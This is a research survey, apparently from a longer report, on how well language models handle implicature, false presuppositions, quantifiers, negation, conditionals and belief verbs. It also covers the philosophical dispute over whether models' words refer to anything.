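Without examples, the best versions of the base models scored between 51% and 61%, and the researchers concluded that pretraining at the scale of the time had not produced pragmatic understanding. The two Cohere models give the cleanest comparison because one is a tuned version of the other. The tuned model scored barely higher than the untuned one without examples, but ten points higher with five. Its score rose just as much when the examples had random answers, so the examples mostly taught it the format. A model may therefore score low without examples partly because it isn't primed to answer yes or no.

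OpenAI did not release GPT-4's probabilities, so GPT-4 had to write its answers. When it reasoned in writing first, it scored 86.5%, about the same as people. Models persistently got one exchange wrong, in which the question "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" is answered "You can't rely on it", implying that there is a bus. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 answered wrongly for all six wordings of the prompt. With it, GPT-4 answered correctly for five.

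Hu and colleagues compared seven models with 374 people on seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor and white lies. The largest models scored above chance on almost every task. Like people, they usually chose the literal reading when they were wrong. They did worst on humour, irony and replies that break Grice's maxims. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, for instance, chose people's preferred punchline only 55% of the time. The only base model was a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which scored at chance, so the study could not separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

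### How much comes before post-training

Newer base models scored higher than earlier ones. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the yes-or-no test on them without examples. OLMo-2 scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters and 75.5% with 32 billion, and Qwen3 scored 69.5% with 4 billion. Before any post-training, the 32-billion-parameter model covered about 70% of the distance between guessing and the human average. The test exchanges have been public since 2020, so the newer models' training text may include some of them.

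Yu and colleagues also built a harder test from pairs of replies that say much the same thing in different ways. Asked "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague might answer, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke about a routine. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o drafted the items, and three of the researchers kept the 650 they all approved. Swapping the order of the replies doubled the total to 1,300.

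The researchers tested 22 models. Most came from families with versions saved after each of three training stages: pretraining; supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses; and preference optimisation, which makes it favour the kind of response raters prefer. GPT-4.1 compared each explanation with a reference and scored it out of ten. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models after preference optimisation generally reached 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also chose between explanations from two training stages.

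| Model | Fine-tuned preferred to base | Preference-optimised preferred to fine-tuned | Preference-optimised preferred to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

Fine-tuning made the largest OLMo-2 slightly worse, so later training stages do not always improve performance. The later gains are also hard to interpret, because preference optimisation teaches models to write explanations that a judge likes. Human raters agreed fairly well with the judge, GPT-4.1, but good presentation could sway them too. The yes-or-no test is less open to this problem, and prediction alone accounts for most of the models' performance on it. *PUB* (2024), a collection of pragmatic tests, likewise found that instruction tuning helped small models, while large base models did about as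 well as their tuned versions.

### Familiar examples and controlled variants

These scores could reflect familiarity with the examples. "Some" implying "not all" is the textbook implicature, and the training text probably contains many explanations of it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found that this is a serious problem for at least one kind of item. In their test, a model reads a remark such as "Some places nail them for tax" and judges whether a statement such as "Not all places do" is true. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, still got every "some" item right when the researchers removed the remark, which is possible because a model can guess, without pragmatics, that not all places do a given thing.

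Hu and colleagues found mixed evidence. When they shuffled the words of the stories, the best three models still did reasonably well on most tasks apart from metaphor, which suggests that the models relied heavily on individual words. But when the researchers removed the stories, accuracy fell most for irony, in both models and people. The models were using the stories to interpret remarks like "It is so pleasant here," which is sincere from a contented passenger but ironic from a father whose children are fighting in the back seat.

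Cancellation is a better test of whether a model follows the conversation. Suppose Bo offers to help and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo will infer that Cai needs him to buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have managed it by now, Bo should drop that inference. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues wrote or found such cancellations for 271 implicatures. A model passes if it assigns the implicature a probability above 50% after the first remark and a lower probability after the second.

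| Source of the conversation | People recognise the implicature | Best model recognises it | People recognise it and update | Best model recognises it and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short invented exchanges | 91% | 81% | 90% | 76% |
| Recorded telephone calls | 78% | 60% | 72% | 40% |

On the telephone calls, every model except Llama 3.3 recognised fewer than half of the implicatures. The comparison with people is only approximate, because a person's rating had to be above that person's own average, while a model's probability had to be above 50%. The researchers also estimated the probabilities of OpenAI's models from ten sampled answers. GPT-5.4 passed only 32% of the time when the second remark strengthened an implicature from the calls, but its estimated probability could not rise if all ten answers were already "true".

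Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept the wording of questions the same and varied the context. When a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host beside an open, drafty window, the guest wants the window closed. In another context, the same words could be an offer to turn on the heater or a simple question. The model chooses from five meanings, and the wrong ones are plausible in other contexts, so remembering what a question usually means is not enough to choose correctly.

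On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%, while people scored 88% and guessing would score 20%. Some of the gap between models and people comes from how Arai and Ren chose the items. They kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which guarantees a high human score if it comes from the same annotators. They also chose the hard items partly by looking for disagreement between annotators and models. GPT-4o scored 62% on the hard items and 82% on the full set.

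The scores are still far too high for a model that used only the usual meaning of each question. Word matching could help with some items, since a context that mentions a window favors an answer about a window. But models typically err by reading too much into the context. For example, when an older sibling "confidently" offered to carry some shopping, models interpreted this as an insult about the younger one's strength, whereas people interpreted it as an offer of help.

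### Longer dialogue in two languages

In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) compared short invented stories with longer television scenes, in English and Mandarin Chinese. Their benchmark has 1,886 items. They reused the English stories from Hu and colleagues and adapted them for Chinese readers rather than translating them literally. The scenes come from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese comedy *My Own Swordsman*. Ten native speakers of each language answered the questions about the scenes. The table gives the average for humour, irony and broken maxims, the three phenomena in both formats.

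| | English stories | English scenes | Chinese stories | Chinese scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% | 95.9% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% | 84.9% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7% | 50.6% | 74.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.9% | 40.6% | 54.2% | 22.8% |
| Native speakers | not tested | 76.7% | not tested | 82.5% |

All eight models did worse on the scenes than on the short stories, so their scores on the stories overstate how well they follow dialogue. But Gemini-3.5-Flash, with its built-in reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum, scored higher than the native speakers on five of the six sets of scenes, scoring lower only on maxims in Chinese. It is therefore no longer true that all models do worse than people on pragmatics tests of this kind.

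Familiarity with the scripts may have helped the model here too. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the contexts but kept the dialogue, and the right answer to each humour item is the punchline from the script. A model trained on the script might pick that punchline from memory, without using the context to judge whether it fits. This explanation works less well for the irony and maxims items, because the researchers wrote all the answers.

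When models and people were wrong about the scenes, the models chose the literal reading more often. The difference was largest for Chinese irony, where literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of people's.

### Training on what a speaker could have said

A literal reading often goes wrong because it ignores what the speaker could have said instead. If Nate's wife had only wanted to know his plans, she would have had no reason to point at the garbage. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said, which is also the basis of the rational speech acts model.

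The researchers used no human-written training examples and no stronger model. Qwen3-14B wrote 6,000 problems about implied meaning and kept the 3,000 it rated best. It then solved them under an instruction to compare each utterance with likely alternatives, and kept the solutions it judged correct. The researchers trained it on those solutions with the instruction removed, so that it would learn to make the comparison unprompted. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that the original model judged correct.

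| Version of Qwen3-14B | Items from Hu and colleagues | Exchanges from Ruis and colleagues | Metonymy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.7% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| Trained without comparing alternatives | 84.6% | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| Trained to compare alternatives | 85.8% | 86.5% | 80.3% |
| People | 86.4% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

Metonymy is the use of one thing's name for another, as when "the White House" means the US administration. The average gain was 5.5 points, but the version trained without the comparison gained 3.0, so a little over half of the improvement came from general practice on pragmatic problems. As expected, literal readings on the items from Hu and colleagues fell from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22. Unsupported inferences did not become rarer, which suggests that a model can learn to look for alternatives without learning which of them the context supports.

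The training barely changed the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, which went from 55.8% to 56.0%. Getting better at inferring speakers' intentions does not by itself make a model's answers about the world more accurate.

### Judging an utterance and producing one

Most of these tests treat the model as a listener, whereas an assistant mostly has to speak. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested models in both roles on the same items. One set, in German, relied on the fact that "a sun" sounds wrong where a speaker could say "the sun", because "the" presupposes that there is only one, and everybody knows there is only one sun. The models acted as speakers by choosing between two words to fill a gap, and as listeners by judging whether a finished sentence was appropriate.

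Many models were better at judging than at filling the gap. Qwen-3-14B, for example, was 56 points more accurate at judging. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word for the gap but scored 14 and 18 points lower at judging. Success on an item in one task often did not predict success on it in the other. GPT-4o filled the gap correctly for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of those it had misjudged. A good multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence about what a model will write.

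Sieker and Zarrieß also compared three models in the two roles on German questions with false political presuppositions. On one set, Mistral-7B rejected the false presupposition in only 2% of its own replies, but as a judge it correctly classified just over 30% of replies as accepting it, rejecting it or unclear. Random guessing among three labels would be right a third of the time, and the judge was explicitly given the false presupposition, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2% figure is more informative, because in ordinary conversation nobody points out the false presupposition.

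### Questions with false presuppositions

The question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" presupposes that a linguist invented it. A model that answers with any name accepts this false presupposition and adds a second falsehood. Accommodating a presupposition is usually cooperative, as when Bob accepted that Alice had a sister, but it produces hallucinations when the presupposition is false and the model builds on it.

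Annotators found a false presupposition in about a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a collection from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports a test of five models on 500 of the questions with false presuppositions and 500 sound ones. The models were about as confident when they built on a false presupposition as when they answered a sound question. Using their confidence to detect the false presuppositions gave a ROC-AUC of between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.50 is chance.

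Asking the models directly whether the question was sound worked only slightly better, with results of 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and unsound ones 0.84. Politeness therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because if the models had recognised the false presuppositions and merely gone along with them, asking directly should have separated sound questions from unsound ones much better.

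Failing to correct a false presupposition can have serious consequences in medicine. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), researchers wrote 585 patient questions with false presuppositions, and cancer experts checked the questions. No model corrected the false presuppositions in more than 30% of them. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, and the researchers designed the questions to mislead models. The figure therefore does not measure how often the assistants of late 2026 fail with ordinary patients. According to *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), an earlier study of health questions found that models agreed with false claims more often when the questions presupposed them more strongly.

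The usual remedy is to have a model list a question's presuppositions and check each one before answering. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods that do better on questions with false presuppositions tend to do worse on normal ones, because weak fact-checking also rejects true presuppositions. This problem is easy to miss in benchmarks that contain too many false presuppositions. Suppose a checker catches 60% of false presuppositions and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, half with false presuppositions, it makes 300 justified corrections and 50 mistaken ones. If only 5% of users' questions have false presuppositions, it makes 30 justified corrections and 95 mistaken ones per 1,000 questions.

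## Quantifiers, negation, conditionals and belief verbs, proofs and tests since 2023

A model that builds on a false presupposition may just lack the relevant fact. Logical words test its grasp of meaning more clearly, because they depend much less on factual knowledge. Knowing what "all" and "not" mean is enough to tell that "All athletes smoke" contradicts "Ann is an athlete who does not smoke", even for someone who knows nothing about Ann. These words also have an exact effect on truth conditions. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models and human linguistic cognition* (2025) contrasts "all" and "some", which have the same truth conditions in every context, with "many" and "few", whose truth conditions vary, since forty people are many at a dinner party but few at a football match.

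Word patterns can easily mislead a model about negation, since adding "not" reverses a sentence's truth value while barely changing its words. BERT and RoBERTa, masked models from 2018 and 2019, completed both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a" and "A teacher is not most likely teaching at a" with "school". Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, found that RoBERTa-large gave the same completion with and without "not" for 32 of 51 such pairs, and BERT-large for 30. These failures are now mostly of historical interest. They were also weaker evidence than they looked, because people usually deny things that somebody might have believed ("A whale is not a fish"), so a good predictor will predict plausible words after "not" too.

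### The proof about "every"

In 2023, Asher and colleagues claimed to prove that no language model, however large, can learn the meaning of "every". If they are right, no model can learn entailment either, because entailment concerns every possible circumstance.

A text can represent a domain of objects. "Object 1 is blue, object 2 is not blue, object 3 is blue" describes a domain of three objects, and an endless text of the same kind describes an infinite one. "Every object is blue" is true in a domain if "not blue" never occurs in its text. This approach builds on continuation semantics, in which an expression's meaning is the set of longer texts that can continue it. One sentence entails another when every text that fits the first also fits the second. The approach suits language models, which assign probabilities to continuations, and it avoids Bender and Koller's objection because it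 needs nothing outside the text.

The main argument has four steps:

1. A model has learned "every" only if some fixed number α separates the texts. Given that every object is blue, the model must assign a probability above α to the texts that fit and to no others.
2. A language model multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens, so the longer a text is, the lower its probability. Asher and colleagues call a distribution "non-degenerate" if enough extra text lowers the probability by any chosen amount, down to zero.
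3. Whatever α works for texts about n objects, some longer text in which everything is blue will fall below it, and the model will wrongly exclude that text.
4. "Every" applies to domains of any size, including infinite ones, so the model has not learned it.

Asher and colleagues conclude that each model can master "every" only up to some maximum number of objects. The result extends to any concept whose application cannot always be settled by a finite stretch of text. By this standard, models cannot learn "some" either. One blue object is enough to show that "Some object is blue" is true, but in an infinite domain no finite list can show that it is false. Asher and colleagues also include "never", "always", "if" and "because". They accept that a finite sample may be enough for many ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives.

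### The fixed threshold

Suppose that after "Every object is blue", a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "is blue" and 0.01 to "is not blue" for each new object. The objects come in a fixed order, so there is only one all-blue text of each length.

| Number of objects | Probability of the all-blue text | Probability of a text with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0037 |
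| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 0.00000044 |

A probability threshold of 0.1 separates the all-blue text from texts with exceptions for 10 or 100 objects but fails for 1,000, as the proof predicts. But at every length, the all-blue text is 99 times as probable as a text with one exception. A threshold that shrinks with length, such as 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ for n objects, therefore separates them for any finite n. The impossibility comes from requiring the same threshold at every length, which the meaning of "every" does not require.

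The second step also needs more support. A product of positive numbers below 1 shrinks with each new factor, but it need not approach zero. For example, if the model gave "is blue" a probability of 1 − 1/(k+1)² for the k-th object, the probability of the all-blue text would never drop below one half. Real networks calculate with limited precision, so they probably cannot keep moving the probability closer to 1 in this way. This gap therefore matters less than the threshold.

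A direct question avoids the difficulty. If someone gives a model a list and asks "Is every object blue?", the model has to predict only one more word, however long the list is. A simple program can always answer correctly by tracking whether a non-blue object has appeared. The proof leaves open whether training can find such a program.

Infinite domains raise the same problem of induction as the hidden number in the 2021 proof, and people face it too. People reach conclusions about such domains by reasoning from rules, such as the conclusion that every multiple of four is even. Humans have learned "every", so learning it cannot require sorting endless lists by inspection.

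Asher and colleagues also give a version of the proof that does not depend on falling probabilities and instead assumes a learner that starts with no preference among hypotheses. After seeing domains of up to n objects, this learner has no more reason to think that "every" covers all the objects than that it covers only the first n. Guerzhoy's point about learners that prefer simple theories applies here, because a network's architecture makes some rules easier to learn than others. Asher and colleagues say they do not know whether their claims hold under other assumptions about learning. There seems to be no published reply to the proof.

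Asher and colleagues' experiments did find failures. BERT-large was tested on whether everything was blue, given pairs of sentences such as "The car is blue. The house is red." It got all five pairs with matching colours and all five with different colours right. RoBERTa-large was right about all nine lists without an exception but only four of the 53 with one, and it got none of the 45 of those with five or more objects right. The proof poorly explains these results, because five objects is a very short list and always answering "yes" would produce almost the same scores. In January 2023 ChatGPT answered that everything on a shirt was blue, although the description gave no colour for the fifteen hearts. This mistake is more interesting, but Asher and colleagues call these chatbot examples anecdotal.

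### Strong hallucinations

Asher and Bhar extended the argument to answers that could not be true in any circumstances, unlike the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, which is false but could have been true. A strong hallucination, in their sense, occurs when the probability a model assigns to a claim is far from any that a coherent judge could assign, whatever the world was like. Contradictions are the clearest cases. They prompted Llama 2 to consider whether a second sentence could be false if the first was true, and to answer "entailment" if it could not. Given "A young girl rides her bike" and "This little girl is riding her bike", the model wrote that the second could not be false, then answered "neutral".

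Asher and Bhar claim to prove that such errors are inevitable. Coherent probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. A language model must divide its probability among everything that might come next, so its probabilities for "Ann smokes" and "Ann does not smoke" add up to less than 1. Asher and Bhar's definition counts this as strong hallucination.

This confuses the probability that somebody writes a sentence with the probability that the sentence is true. In the earlier example of entirely truthful writers, a writer who believes that Mary has two cats has a one-in-three chance of writing "Mary has a cat" next, and never writes that she does not. The two probabilities add up to one third, so a writer who never says anything false would count as strongly hallucinating. A better way to estimate a model's degree of belief, if it has one, is to ask it about the sentence and compare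 its probabilities for "true" and "false".

A second result, that a model will eventually hallucinate in any long enough chain of reasoning, is based on the falling probability of the chain. The probability of a particular wording falls even when every step is correct. If each of five valid steps can be worded in ten equally likely ways, each version of the chain has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and all the versions are correct. Errors can still build up. A model that makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps will complete 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time, but that figure depends on the error rate, which the proof does not establish.

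The remedy that Asher and Bhar propose is more useful than the proofs. They treat "not" as an operation on probabilities rather than as one more word to process:

μ(not φ | C) = 1 − μ(φ | C)

where μ is the model's probability, φ is a claim and C is the context. In their example, the model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris at 0.8, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. The rule then gives "not Paris" 0.2, "not Toulouse" 0.85 and "not Marseille" 0.95. To fill a gap after "not", they take the model's five best completions of the positive sentence and reverse their order. The same word can then no longer come top both with and without "not".

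They also used the method to judge whether one sentence entails another when either contains a negation. It raised Llama 2's accuracy from 71% to 80% on one collection. On another, after the model had been trained further on sentences without added negations, the method raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. The researchers had already marked which part of each sentence "not" applied to, and much of the difficulty in ordinary text is working that out. The gains show that explicit rules helped a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, but not whether better-trained models need them.

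### "If", "must" and "might"

In possible-worlds semantics, "It must be raining" is true if it is raining in every world compatible with what is known, and "It might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one such world. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested 29 models on inferences with "must", "might" and "if". They wrote 20 versions of each inference in ordinary English and 20 with nonsense words ("If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled"), so that knowledge of the world could not help.

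Inferences with "if" are hard to grade because textbook logic accepts some that people reject. It counts "if p, then q" as true whenever p is false or q is true. "No student will fail if she studies hard" would then entail that every student will study hard, which is absurd. Textbook logic also allows the inference from "If the match is struck, it will light" to "If the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". Most models rejected that inference, as people do, and a test based on textbook logic would have counted this as an error. Holliday and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy only on inferences whose validity is uncontroversial.

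Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored highest at 89.5%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.2%. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing. Writing out the reasoning before answering raised Mistral 7B's score from 49% to 70% but raised Llama 3.1's by only one point.

Even the best models made some basic mistakes. Almost all of them accepted inferences like "The keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs, so they might be both upstairs and downstairs". Many also contradicted themselves about a dog, Fido, who is either inside or in the garden. Someone who doesn't know which can say "Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden" and add "It is not the case that he must be in the garden", but it does not follow that Fido is inside. These models said that it did, but rejected the same inference when the second premise was "Fido might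 not be in the garden". They had agreed elsewhere that the two versions of the premise entail each other.

Holliday and colleagues suspect that the models were extending a familiar pattern, "p or q; not q; so p", to a case where it fails. The models wrongly accepted the version that looks like this pattern and rejected the one that doesn't. This is good evidence that a sentence's form can override its truth conditions, at least in models from 2024 and earlier.

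In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with "probably". For example, if two independent events each have a probability of 0.6, each will probably happen, but they probably won't both happen, because the probability of both is only 0.36. The benchmark has 14,320 questions. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer was "yes" and its accuracy on those where it was "no", so a model that always said "yes" would score zero. Only nine models did better than chance. Changing only how a question expressed its negation, as in "incorrect" or "not correct", moved accuracy by up to 64 points. Part of that may be pragmatic, because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Most of the models were open-weight (anyone can download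 them), and only a few were closed commercial models.

### Conditionals as people use them

People often infer more from a conditional than follows from its truth conditions. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€", and Paul does not mow it. When asked whether he got the money, people said no in more than 88% of such cases. In another, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and John is not hungry. Here, 57% of the time, people said there was pizza, since John's hunger does not affect what is in the oven.

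The models matched people when the if-clause was true but did much worse when it was false. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed the textbook truth table and rarely gave the answers that people favoured. Another eight read every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3, for example, gave the expected answer to 97% of the items like the lawn example but 17% of those like the pizza example. Models built for reasoning did no better overall than the others.

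This is a failure of pragmatics more than of truth conditions. Taken literally, neither of Mary's sentences settles the question when its if-clause is false, so a model that said it could not tell would be right about the literal meaning but be marked wrong. The expected answer about the pizza is also a weak standard, because 43% of human answers differed from it. The rigid "only if" reading is a clearer fault, because it applies one rule to sentences that people interpret differently.

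### "I believe that"

Linguists call "know" a factive verb because it presupposes that what follows it is true. "Believe" is not factive, so "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true if the speaker believes it, whatever the capital is. If a user says this and then asks "Do I believe that Sydney is the capital?", the answer is yes.

Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on statements of fact and belief, according to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Models released since May 2024 were about 91% accurate at judging whether statements were true. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, and they tended to correct the user instead. When the statement began "Mary believes that", the drop was 1.6%. Older models had drops of 38.6% for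 the user's beliefs and 15.5% for Mary's. The newer models' much smaller drop for Mary suggests that they understood "believe", since a model that misunderstood the verb should have had as much trouble with her beliefs as with the user's.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten post-trained open-weight models by adding one instruction to the question. The table shows how often the models correctly confirmed what the user had said when the claim itself was false.

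| What the user says | No added instruction | Told to check the facts | Told not to check the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models evidently could report a false belief but often answered whether the claim was true instead. Consistent with this, they were right about false beliefs 25.1% of the time when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, compared with 75.8% when they did not. The question itself may encourage the confusion, since people rarely ask whether they believe something they have just said they believe, and a cooperative listener might assume it has some other purpose. Even with the helpful instruction, though, the models denied or failed to confirm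 about one false belief in five.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, found that both people and models were readier to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". The verb affected people about as much as it affected a typical model, so the statistics of text could explain its effect on people. People were more sensitive than the models to what John actually knew, which those statistics do not explain.

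### Following a stated meaning

Since experts disagree about some ordinary uses of "if" and "not", researchers have also tested whether models can follow a definition they are given. Andrieu and Sileo (2026), in *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, wrote pairs of problems that differed only in one stated rule about possible worlds. In one pair, the premise is that everything that exists now is approved in every accessible world, and the model must decide whether it follows that everything in those worlds is approved. It follows if the rule is that no new objects can appear, but not if the rule is only that existing objects cannot disappear. A model passed only if it got both versions right, so one that ignored the rule would score 0%, and random answers would score 25%.

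Four of the five models scored between 2.5% and 25% when they had to answer without reasoning first. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 65%, or 89.7% on the pairs where both its answers were in a usable format. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.4% to 88.1% on the same problems, so its score without reasoning was a poor measure of what it could work out.

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, did something similar for "not" in rulebooks, where it often means "has not been shown to be true". Suppose Ann qualifies for a benefit if Ben does not, and Ben qualifies if Ann does not. The rules allow two consistent outcomes, one in which only Ann qualifies and one in which only Ben does. Ann qualifies on a reading that requires her to qualify in at least one outcome, but not on a reading that requires both. On a third reading, her status takes a separate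 value, "undefined".

When told which reading to use, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly on the main set of 120 rulebooks. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly perfect except on the reading that allows "undefined", where it scored 81% because it tended to answer "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three older open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading, and often changed their answers when the researchers only reordered the rules. The rulebooks in the main set were all of similar complexity, so the perfect scores do not show how the best models would do on much larger ones. Still, those scores make it hard to argue that systems built on next-token prediction cannot handle negation.

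### How much the objective explains

Next-token prediction only weakly penalizes inconsistency about rare constructions. A network that relies on "p or q; not q; so p" will predict almost all text well, and the mistake will barely raise its training loss, because sentences like the ones about Fido hardly ever appear in print. The objective also rewards reproducing the invalid arguments people write. Both effects make some errors likely, but more training or written reasoning could overcome them.

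Models' trouble with false beliefs may come from post-training instead. Raters who want assistants to correct misconceptions could teach a model to correct a user who only wanted an acknowledgement. Post-training may also explain much of the high scores of 2026, because developers use it to improve written reasoning. Separating its effects from those of prediction would require giving the same questions to base models and their post-trained versions. The 2026 tests of stated meanings and of users' beliefs included only post-trained models.

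## Whether a model's words refer or mean anything, the dispute since 2023

Most of the tests so far graded models' answers as right or wrong, which makes sense only if the answers mean something, and some philosophers deny that they do. The disagreement covers three questions that are easy to confuse. Do the words in an output have a standing meaning, which English gives them regardless of who uses them? Does the model refer to anything by using them? And does it mean anything by producing them, as Grice's passer-by meant that the garage might sell petrol?

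A word can refer to something other than what its user is referring to. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and remark that Jones is raking leaves. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, although they are talking about Smith.

Philosophers have adapted an example from Hilary Putnam in which ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The words seem to be an English sentence whatever produced them, which makes standing meaning look like the easy case, but few people would say that the ants had produced a false sentence about Sydney. Much of the dispute is about whether a model's output is more like the ants' trail or a friend's text message.

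### The externalist case

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's mind, such as where the word came from. Kripke and Putnam developed the view in the 1970s, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, applied it to language models. Their central case is Luke, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads an article consisting of one sentence, which credits Peano with proving in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the news to a friend. It is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. The argument then has four steps:

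1. Luke's message is false, and it is false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel instead. He has never met Peano and could not tell the two men apart. Reference therefore does not require true beliefs, experience or an ability to recognise the thing.
3. What connects Luke's word to Peano is its history. The article's author learned the name from other people, who learned it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano.
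4. A model trained on the same article receives a word with the same history. If the model belongs to the community that uses the name, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

If a name referred to whoever best fitted its user's beliefs, Luke would have said something true about Gödel, which seems clearly wrong.

Putnam made the same point about general words. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Speakers can also rely on experts to fix what their words refer to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

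This argument and the octopus argument could both be right. Bender and Koller argued that a system cannot learn from text how words connect to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a system's words can connect to the world even if the system has not learned how they do. A model's "Peano" could therefore refer to Peano even if the model knew as little about him as Luke does.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim that their argument is decisive, because its fourth step depends on whether a model belongs to the community. They count its ability to converse in ordinary ways as some evidence that it does. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, knows the world only through text on a screen, and learns to write messages. Most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent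 reference. But Izzy has a human mind, and one of his messages is a plea to be let out, so the case provides little evidence about a user of words that may have no mind.

### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

Kripke required more than a chain of use. Someone who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If a man hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, his use of the name traces back to the emperor but doesn't refer to him. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, concludes that models can't easily qualify as referring on Kripke's account, since it is doubtful that they intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention must be very slight, because young children use names successfully without any thoughts about reference or communities. At most, children have an implicit intention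 to go along with how other people use the word. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have even that.

Ostertag also argues that history alone does not determine what a word refers to. All the water that people ever called "water" contained oxygen, so oxygen is as much part of the word's history as H₂O. Something else must explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. This is a gap in externalism, but it concerns how a community's word first got its reference. English speakers had somehow settled what "water" refers to long before anyone built a language model, and a borrower needs only to inherit that reference. Kripke's condition on borrowers is therefore the more serious obstacle.

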